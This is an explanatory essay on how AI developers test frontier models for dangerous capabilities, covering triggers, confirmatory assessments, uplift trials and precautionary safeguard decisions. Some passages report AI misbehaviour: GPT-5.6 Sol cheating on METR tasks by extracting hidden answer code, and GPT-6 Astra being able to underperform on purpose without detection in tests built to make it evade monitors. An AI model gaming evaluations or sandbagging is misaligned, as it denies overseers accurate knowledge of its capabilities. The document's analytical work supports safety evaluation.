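Moving the cut after a false alarm can save specialists' time, but it is risky because one harmless model's score is little evidence of how a dangerous model would score. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, raising the referral cut from 8 problems to 16 avoids examining 520 harmless models but also clears 9 dangerous ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version of the framework, describes that version as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies strongly to a cut that the company can move without publishing the old or new value.

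At least two successive Google models have triggered the alert for cyberattacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a passage from Google's model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses technology companies' documents. Either a sensitive trigger with many false alarms or a confirmatory analysis that missed two dangerous models would produce this pattern. We cannot estimate from these alerts how often the trigger misses dangerous models, because that would require a model known to be above the critical level.

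### When every model is referred

A test is **saturated** when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every new model solves 38 to 40 of the 40 problems in the biology test and the cut is 16, the developer refers every model to the second stage. The test's sensitivity is then 100% and its specificity is zero, so the first stage saves no work. The developer needs harder problems, because raising the cut to 39 would not help. A model that solves 39 has a standard error of about one problem, so the difference between 38 and 40 is mostly luck.

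In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated success on tasks related to autonomous replication as enough to require stronger safeguards. In October 2024, it decided that capabilities at that level would not need them and turned the threshold into a first-stage trigger, a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing.

Anthropic's checkpoint for AI research was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Showing that a model had not reached this level was enough, in Anthropic's view, to rule out two more serious AI research thresholds. The lower of these was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model reached the checkpoint, the company would begin testing for the full thresholds and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place.

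METR later measured models by their "50% time horizon", the length of task they complete in half of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

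The comparison is loose because METR's standard is half the tasks in its collection, while Anthropic's policy specifies "a wide range" of tasks. Even so, the leading Claude models went from below the checkpoint's range to well past it within about 15 months. A test of two-to-eight-hour tasks would now send practically every new frontier model to the second stage. METR's measure has a similar problem, since METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

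A checkpoint of this kind gives a warning only once, when a model first reaches it. After that, the developer needs a harder test to distinguish a model just past the checkpoint from one that can do a researcher's whole job. Such a test is difficult to build. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

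A saturated first-stage test can send specialists more models than they have time to examine. The developer must then restrict models without a full examination, raise the threshold, or let some models through. Saturation does not itself cause misses, since the specialists can still reach the right verdict on the models they examine. Replacing the test with a harder one brings back the risk of misses, because its designers have to guess how a dangerous model would score on it.

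### When the test draws out too little

Weak elicitation is harder to notice than saturation because it produces reassuring results. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N (letting the model try a problem several times and counting its best answer) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers).

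Leaving out best-of-N alone can lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving each of 40 problems on any one attempt. It solves 6 on average with one attempt at each, well below the cut of 16. With five independent attempts, its chance on each problem is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, and it solves about 22. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that fails a problem once for lack of knowledge will probably fail it again. Some attackers also couldn't tell which of five answers was right. A trigger should normally include the extra attempts anyway, because overestimating a harmless model only leads to an examination.

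Anthropic said in its review that it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report, believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and was now tracking such gaps systematically. A member of its staff later clarified that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have made them cross.

This is a good argument if the margin was large. A model that solves 6 problems with poor elicitation and 10 with good elicitation is below a cutoff of 16 either way. But the developer has to estimate the margin from the same tests that underestimated the model. Anthropic's case is weaker still because it also admitted that, in one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer its policy then required, and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

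Anthropic's 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus set its first-stage cuts at "yellow lines", test results beyond which the company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Teams informally estimated that, with three more months of work on elicitation and no further basic training, the model had a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomy and a 30% chance of passing at least one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its margin was therefore small when measured to the yellow lines, but larger when measured to the capability threshold, because Anthropic had deliberately set the yellow lines lower. These estimates suggest that better elicitation could have changed some first-stage results, but they do not show whether the margin in the October review was adequate, because that review covered a later round of tests.

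OpenAI tries to prevent such misses by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. If it plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the tests should also include fine-tuning, because anyone can modify the model after release. Models may also deliberately underperform during a test, in which case a low score is poor evidence that they lack the capability.

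A low threshold can compensate for weak elicitation only if the developer knows roughly how much capability the test misses. In the best-of-N example, the threshold would have to fall from 16 to about 4 to refer most models that score 6 on one attempt but could score 22 on five to the second stage, and many harmless models would also score above 4. Improving first-stage elicitation is usually better, even though it makes the test more expensive.

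### Which cuts outsiders can check

The table compares what the public knows about each trigger with the evidence that it catches dangerous models.

| Trigger | What refers a model | Published number | Evidence of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation | 10²⁵ operations | None measured; efficient small models can fall below it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Growth since the last full assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | None measured; depends on the earlier model's distance from the threshold |
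| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A regular report, or a judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" | Three to six months for the reports only | None measured; depends on staff judgement between reports |
| OpenAI | Scores on automated tests | None in the framework | No sensitivity stated in the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Test results and expert opinion | None in the framework | Repeated cyber alerts show that it can fire, not how often it misses |

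Most of the published thresholds are for triggers that measure danger only indirectly. Anyone with a developer's training records can check whether a model's training exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but that number is a weak indicator of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use tests that measure the relevant capability more directly, but their frameworks do not state the cutoffs.

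Anthropic once published a threshold for a first-stage test, in its 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus. A model crossed the yellow line for autonomy if it succeeded on at least half of five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as a success if the model completed it in at least one of ten attempts. Because the threshold was public, outsiders could see that the rule made it easy to count a task as a success, as a first-stage test should, and that with only five tasks, one unlucky result could decide whether a model crossed the line. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)* also uses yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable levels.

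Developers have good reason to leave such cutoffs out of their policies. Anthropic stopped prespecifying its tests in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The software tasks also showed that a score can lose most of its meaning from one year to the next.

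But earlier in 2024 Anthropic had argued that publishing cutoff scores in advance helps protect them from commercial pressure, even if the cutoffs are somewhat crude. A developer could meet both concerns by recording the cutoff before each round of tests and publishing it with the results. The tests could still change from one model to the next, and readers would know whether the company had moved the cutoff after seeing the score.

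## Confirmatory assessment of AI models

An automated trigger produces a score, even if the developer does not publish the cutoff. A confirmatory assessment may instead produce a working computer attack, a comparison of two groups of volunteers or a set of expert opinions. Such varied results make it harder to decide in advance what should clear a model, and neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's former policy gives a numerical cutoff.

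### What the specialists do

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up a promising answer and judge whether it would work, which marking software often cannot do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. One answer was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on a test of evading safety screening. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found possible problems with the plan's efficiency and reliability, so it remains unclear whether the plan would work.

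An uplift trial measures whether people do better with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model and the internet or only the internet. These trials come closest to what OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes, which is help to a person with basic training. Some trials use computer tasks, while others use hands-on laboratory work. Laboratory trials are expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early pilot with ChatGPT o1 that had too few participants for statistically significant results. Watching the participants work still helped the researchers identify points where controls might stop malicious users without hindering others.

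Outside evaluators bring their own tests and have no product to launch, but they depend on the developer for access and time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not finish part of its work on whether Astra might evade monitoring, and said the short testing period limited the depth of its analysis. The developer may also control what evaluators publish. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

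OpenAI's Deep Dives can include any of these methods and anything else the Safety Advisory Group requests. The framework sets no minimum content or duration, and no threshold for passing. This freedom lets specialists pursue whatever looks most worrying, but nobody can state the sensitivity of Deep Dives in general, since each one may be a different test. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it judges that a release needs deeper testing and this is feasible.

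### Who has to prove what

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic required its comprehensive assessment to show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold, even with the improvements in prompting and tools that were likely to become widely available.

The staff had to meet four criteria. First, they had to make a compelling case that they had identified the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model, and had left no substantial risk untested. Second, their tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for such misuse, and they had to check that low scores were not caused by faults in the tests. Third, they had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get round its refusals, so they tested versions without safety training and considered the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could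 use. Fourth, they had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full assessment. Under the policy, they aimed to finish within about a month.

A report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. If they could not conclude that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic would act as though it had.

The invented biology test from the start shows how much the burden of proof matters. The model solved 12 of the 30 specialist problems, below the pass line of 15, so the developer cleared it. But if the problems are equally hard, a model that would solve 15 on average scores 12 or lower about 18% of the time. A score of 12 is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability is below the line. To keep the chance of clearing a model that averages 15 to 5%, the developer would have to require a score of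 10 or lower.

| Model's average score over many such tests | Flagged if it solves 15 or more | Flagged unless it solves 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 (on the line) | 57% | 95% |
| 10 of 30 (well below it) | 4% | 42% |

The stricter standard makes the second stage much more sensitive, but it also produces about ten times as many false alarms among models that average 10. Anthropic foresaw this drawback and wrote in its policy that there may be a long period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. The policy did not specify a confidence level, so the two executives had to decide what counted as "unlikely".

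### GPT-6 Astra

Astra went through both stages within weeks, and OpenAI published much of the evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High, in Astra, which was still in development. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

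Before it had a firm finding, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for Astra's weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A developer can restrict a model while specialists examine it, although the earlier calculation treated these as alternatives. Doing both makes particular sense when a capability could cause harm inside the company before release.

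On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. Several kinds of evidence contributed to this finding.

The public benchmarks alone could not settle the question. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. But the flaws were already public, so Astra might have been trained on them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI concluded that such contamination might have inflated the results.

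The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Because the test used recent flaws, Astra is unlikely to have succeeded merely by remembering the answers. It may still have remembered older techniques, but attackers would benefit from that knowledge too, so it is part of the capability. The test will also become less useful over time, because later models may train on the same disclosures.

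In expert assessments, OpenAI's specialists also tested Astra on real targets, a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

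Astra succeeded on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. An automated grader that checked only whether the attack worked would have recorded the first success and stopped. By having Astra attack the official version, the experts removed a possible source of false alarms and confirmed the finding.

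Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests. The table shows some of its results alongside those from two automated tests that OpenAI ran.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: analysing privately written programs without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI: breaking software of the kinds used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
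| Irregular: the hardest challenges in that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These results show a large improvement over the earlier model, but not all of them indicate the Critical level. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's experts saw successful attacks on two hardened products, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI does not explain how it reconciled these findings.

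OpenAI's verdict is still reasonable, because a working attack demonstrates an ability even when other attempts fail. Those failures may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. If OpenAI had required every assessment to flag the model, it could have cleared the model based on Irregular's result on hardened targets. But OpenAI made a judgement when it generalised from two products to "many" systems, and a stricter reader of the threshold could have said that the company still could not rule out that the model had reached it.

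The two announcements also do not correspond neatly to the two stages, because the statement of 7 August was already based on expert assessments as well as automated results. We therefore cannot tell whether the automated tests alone would have led to Astra's referral, and we can learn little from the case about how sensitive those tests are.

Cyber capability is unusually easy to confirm because a model can demonstrate it alone, on a computer, in a few days. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, however, concerns what a person can do with the model's help. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion. The largest such trial so far suggests that changing it would take a much bigger study than any yet run.

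### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

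Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) succeeded in all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). A developer that used this trial as its second stage and checked only whether the difference was significant would clear the models.

The uncertainty is too large for that. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

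A simple 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. That formula is unreliable for such small counts, and Newcombe's method, which handles them better, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points. At the upper end, the success rate with language models would be 13.5%, about twice the rate without them. Hong and colleagues report the effect as a ratio, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

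The researchers had expected much higher success rates: 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling 90% of the time would have taken roughly 440 people in each group, and this trial already used almost 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory sessions.

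Suppose evaluators initially thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds of success or had no effect. If they learned only that the trial had found no significant difference, the probability of a doubling would fall from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts slightly favour the internet group, so learning them would lower it to about 30%. In the earlier cost example, a developer with no second stage would restrict any model with more than a 1.96% chance of being dangerous. If doubling a novice's odds counts as dangerous help, a 30% probability is far too high to clear a model.

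Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

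Whether the trial's result is reassuring depends on how much help from a model would be too much. OpenAI sets its threshold at "meaningful" help but doesn't specify whether that means multiplying the success rate by 1.5 or by 10. The trial provides good evidence against a tenfold increase but very little against a smaller one. A developer that plans to use a trial to clear a model should therefore decide the smallest effect that matters before choosing the number of participants.

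The trial also did not measure what the models could do for a skilled user. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image to them. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models also changed during the trial when two new ones arrived in August. The results appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

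In contrast to the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains on computer-based tasks for novices who used language models for up to 13 hours. On several tests, these novices outperformed experts. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them. A developer that used this trial as its second stage might conclude that the models were dangerous, but it might clear models of the same generation if it used the laboratory trial instead.

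The two trials' results are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. The laboratory trial measures something closer to the capability the threshold describes, but success was so rare that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The computer-based trial can detect smaller differences, but some of the ability it measures may be of no use in the laboratory.

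### When specialists must rely on judgement

Sometimes the specialists have no test that can settle the question. For this reason, Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold was more subjective than the company wanted. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees to decide that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

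Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But they also work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 colleagues who share tools and discuss the same failures do not give independent opinions. The wording of the question also matters. METR refers to the question of whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Someone who put the chance at 40% could truthfully agree, but a 40% chance does not make the outcome "unlikely". METR also expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered that the chance was under 50%.

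The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that the system for making such decisions had broken down. Anthropic's own response was to make less depend on whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned behaviour only for models above the threshold, but when it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable. In the report for Opus 4.6, it argues that the risk is very low but not negligible. Readers can check that argument even if they distrust the survey, though it doesn't establish whether the model had crossed the threshold.

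GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026, because METR could not agree on a meaningful score for it. METR tried to measure its 50% time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends enormously on how METR counts such attempts:

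| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

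METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was probably a good guess. But a developer already has this kind of benchmark evidence after the first stage, so any fault in the scores could cause errors in both stages. The trend argument also works only for models that follow the trend, and a confirmatory assessment is most needed for a model that has unexpectedly jumped ahead.

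### How far to trust a clean result

These cases suggest that a second-stage finding of danger deserves more trust than a finding of safety. A single working attack is strong evidence of the capability once experts have checked that the model attacked the real product without human help or remembered answers. A model can appear safe for many reasons besides being safe, such as a small sample, unskilled users or too little time.

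A low score may also mean that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in tests designed to make it evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI did not find that Astra had held back in its capability tests, and in its overall alignment tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But evaluators can no longer assume that monitoring would have revealed deliberate underperformance.

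A dangerous capability found in the second stage should therefore be treated as confirmed, but a second stage that finds none should clear the model only if it would probably have detected one if one existed. Evaluators can estimate that probability before they start, as Hong and colleagues did when they planned their trial, and again once they know how many participants succeed without the model. They can also test a weaker claim. A trial that cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate, for instance, may still rule out a tenfold increase, and the developer can decide whether that is enough.

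An insensitive second stage is worth using on very few models, because the whole assessment can never be more sensitive than its second stage. Suppose a trial has a 36% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe one. With the losses from the earlier example, the developer should run the trial only on models with between a 0.83% and a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, clearing those below this range and restricting those above it. With the more sensitive specialists, the upper threshold was 14.3%. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer would do better to apply the safeguards without running the trial.

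## What happens when the confirmatory stage is skipped

A developer that skips the confirmatory assessment, or cannot finish it before a launch, still has to decide what to do with the models its first-stage trigger flagged. It can treat them all as dangerous, clear them all, or release them while specialists finish the assessment. These choices lead to very different results, even with the same trigger.

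### Three defaults

In the earlier example of 100 models, 5 are above the threshold. The trigger refers an average of 4.9 of these, along with 28.5 harmless models. If the developer treats every referred model as dangerous, it misses only the dangerous models that the trigger cleared, an average of 0.1, but has 28.5 false alarms. If it clears every referred model, it has no false alarms but misses all five dangerous models, so it gained nothing by running the trigger.

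The loss from releasing models while their assessment is pending grows with the length of the assessment. This example assumes that each model stays in use for a year and that a dangerous one does harm at a steady rate. With the losses used earlier (1,000 for a miss, 20 for a false alarm and 2 for an assessment), six weeks without safeguards adds a loss of 6/52 of 1,000, or about 115, for each dangerous model. The specialists eventually catch 4.41 dangerous models, so restricting them six weeks late adds a total loss of 509. Every further week adds about 85.

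| What the developer does with referred models | Misses | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines them before release | 0.59 | 1.43 | 685 |
| Treats them all as dangerous | 0.10 | 28.5 | 670 |
| Clears them all | 5.00 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Releases them without safeguards during a six-week assessment | 0.59, plus 4.41 for six weeks | 1.43 after six weeks | 1,191 |
| Releases them without safeguards during a 26-week assessment | 0.59, plus 4.41 for 26 weeks | 1.43 after 26 weeks | 2,876 |
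| Releases them with safeguards during a six-week assessment | 0.10, plus 0.49 after six weeks | 28.5 for six weeks, then 1.43 | 691 |

(The last three totals are slightly too high, because part of the loss of 2 for each assessment was for delaying the release.)

Skipping the second stage is therefore sometimes reasonable. Treating every referral as dangerous has a slightly lower expected loss than examining them all, because the average referred model has a 14.7% chance of being dangerous, just above the upper cut of 14.3%. But clearing them all has about seven times the expected loss. A developer that releases a model before the specialists finish loses far less by applying the safeguards at release and lifting them later than by releasing without them and adding them later.

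But harm may not build up at a steady rate. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the company's stronger safeguards, most of the ways a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve slow processes and repeated questions. Six weeks of access might then cause less than a proportional share of the harm. A cyberattack can be much faster. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took only 12 hours to produce a working attack on an operating system. And a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so even one day of exposure could cause the full harm of 1,000.

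Many models stay at the frontier for much less than a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a six-week assessment of the older model would have ended after its successor was in use.

### What the written rules require

Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to February 2026 was, by default, to treat a model with an unconfirmed referral as though it had passed the threshold. Anthropic then had to upgrade its safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of protection. The follow-up matters because a developer that does not know whether a model has crossed one threshold may also not know how close it is to the next.

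If the stronger safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block some answers or switch to a weaker model for questions in a dangerous field. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if they were not adequately secured.

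The rule was less strict for models already in use. Anthropic had to decide which safeguards a new model needed before releasing it. An existing model could also trigger a new assessment, but the rule did not require Anthropic to withdraw it while the assessment was under way.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no equivalent default. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive. OpenAI calls a Deep Dive "appropriate" if the group needs more evidence to make a recommendation, but the group decides whether it does. The group also has discretion when automated results suggest that a model may have reached, or may be nearing, the Critical level, so the framework never requires a Deep Dive.

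If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group can clear it on automated results alone, but the framework has no rule for a model that scores above them and does not get a Deep Dive. The group could conclude from the same scores that the model had crossed the capability threshold, or decide that the tests were unreliable and clear it. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

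OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally determined that it does. This makes caution easier because the company is less likely to have to choose between delaying a launch and releasing, without protection, a model that may have crossed the threshold.

### Three precautionary designations

A developer makes a **precautionary designation** when it treats a model as above a threshold because it could not rule out that the model has crossed it, without having confirmed that it has. Anthropic and OpenAI made three prominent designations of this kind between May 2025 and February 2026.

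The first was for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. A model needs these if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

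Specialists had examined Opus 4 for Anthropic but had not reached a verdict. The company observed that reaching one takes longer as models approach a threshold. It did conclude that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4.

The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored use of the model, paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights.

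The test results may not have made much difference to this decision. Anthropic had already decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary by then. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It is not clear whether the company ever published a final answer.

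The second designation was for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In July 2025, OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Warning signs had appeared in April, when OpenAI reported that several biology tests put its models close to the High threshold. OpenAI trained the system to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Fortune (2025) also describes software that flagged potentially unsafe requests for experts to review.

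OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed ChatGPT agent's High designation. It repeated its explanation almost word for word when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High. In September 2026, it still treated the much more capable GPT-6 Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. If OpenAI could not confirm the capability in Astra, it is unlikely to have confirmed it in ChatGPT agent.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI had judged its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below the threshold but expected models to cross it soon. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex included safety training, automated monitoring and a system that gave trusted users access to the more advanced capabilities.

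The next month, OpenAI extended its safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By September it had concluded that Astra was above the Critical cyber threshold. That finding shows how quickly the capability was growing, but not whether the designation of GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier was a false alarm.

### Clearing a model close to the threshold

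Three months before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI faced a similar doubt and decided the other way. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covers two models released in April 2025, the first under OpenAI's new framework. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither was High in any category, but the same document describes the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

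The biology verdict rested mainly on four sets of written questions:

| Questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Planning a biological threat, in long answers | Versions that rarely refused scored above 20% at every stage; the test was nearing saturation |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | All models, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | All versions of o3 and o4-mini scored below the experts' consensus answers (54%) |
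| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Both models beat the score that marks the top fifth of PhD experts (63%), but not the consensus answers (80%) |

These results don't clearly support either verdict. The first two tests could no longer rule out much. On the other two, the models did worse than a group of experts working together, but matching such a group is a far higher standard than helping a novice. Without published indicative thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether these scores were high enough to require confirmatory tests.

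Besides running automated tests before this release, OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to test biological and other capabilities, but the system card's section on outside assessments reports no biology results from them. The published evidence for the cyber verdict was stronger. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

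In both April and July, OpenAI had worrying test results and no proof that a novice could use the model to cause severe harm, but it applied the High designation only in July, to ChatGPT agent. It had some grounds for the different treatment, since ChatGPT agent was a newer system with more tools and the company had been expecting to cross the threshold soon. With a written default like Anthropic's, OpenAI would have had to show in April that its models were unlikely to reach the threshold, which would have been difficult after describing them as on the cusp of it.

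### When precaution is the better choice

The case for precaution is strongest when the developer already has the safeguards, because one more designation may then require little extra work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most launches may need few new ones. For biology, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same safeguards as the rest of the GPT-5 family.

The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. The next table changes only the loss from a false alarm and keeps the other values.

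| Loss from a false alarm | Examine models above | Restrict without an examination above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.33% | 14.3% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 65% |

If restricting a harmless model is no worse for the developer than examining it, the developer should never run the second stage. If it is a hundred times as bad, the developer should examine any model whose chance of being dangerous is between 1.3% and 65%.

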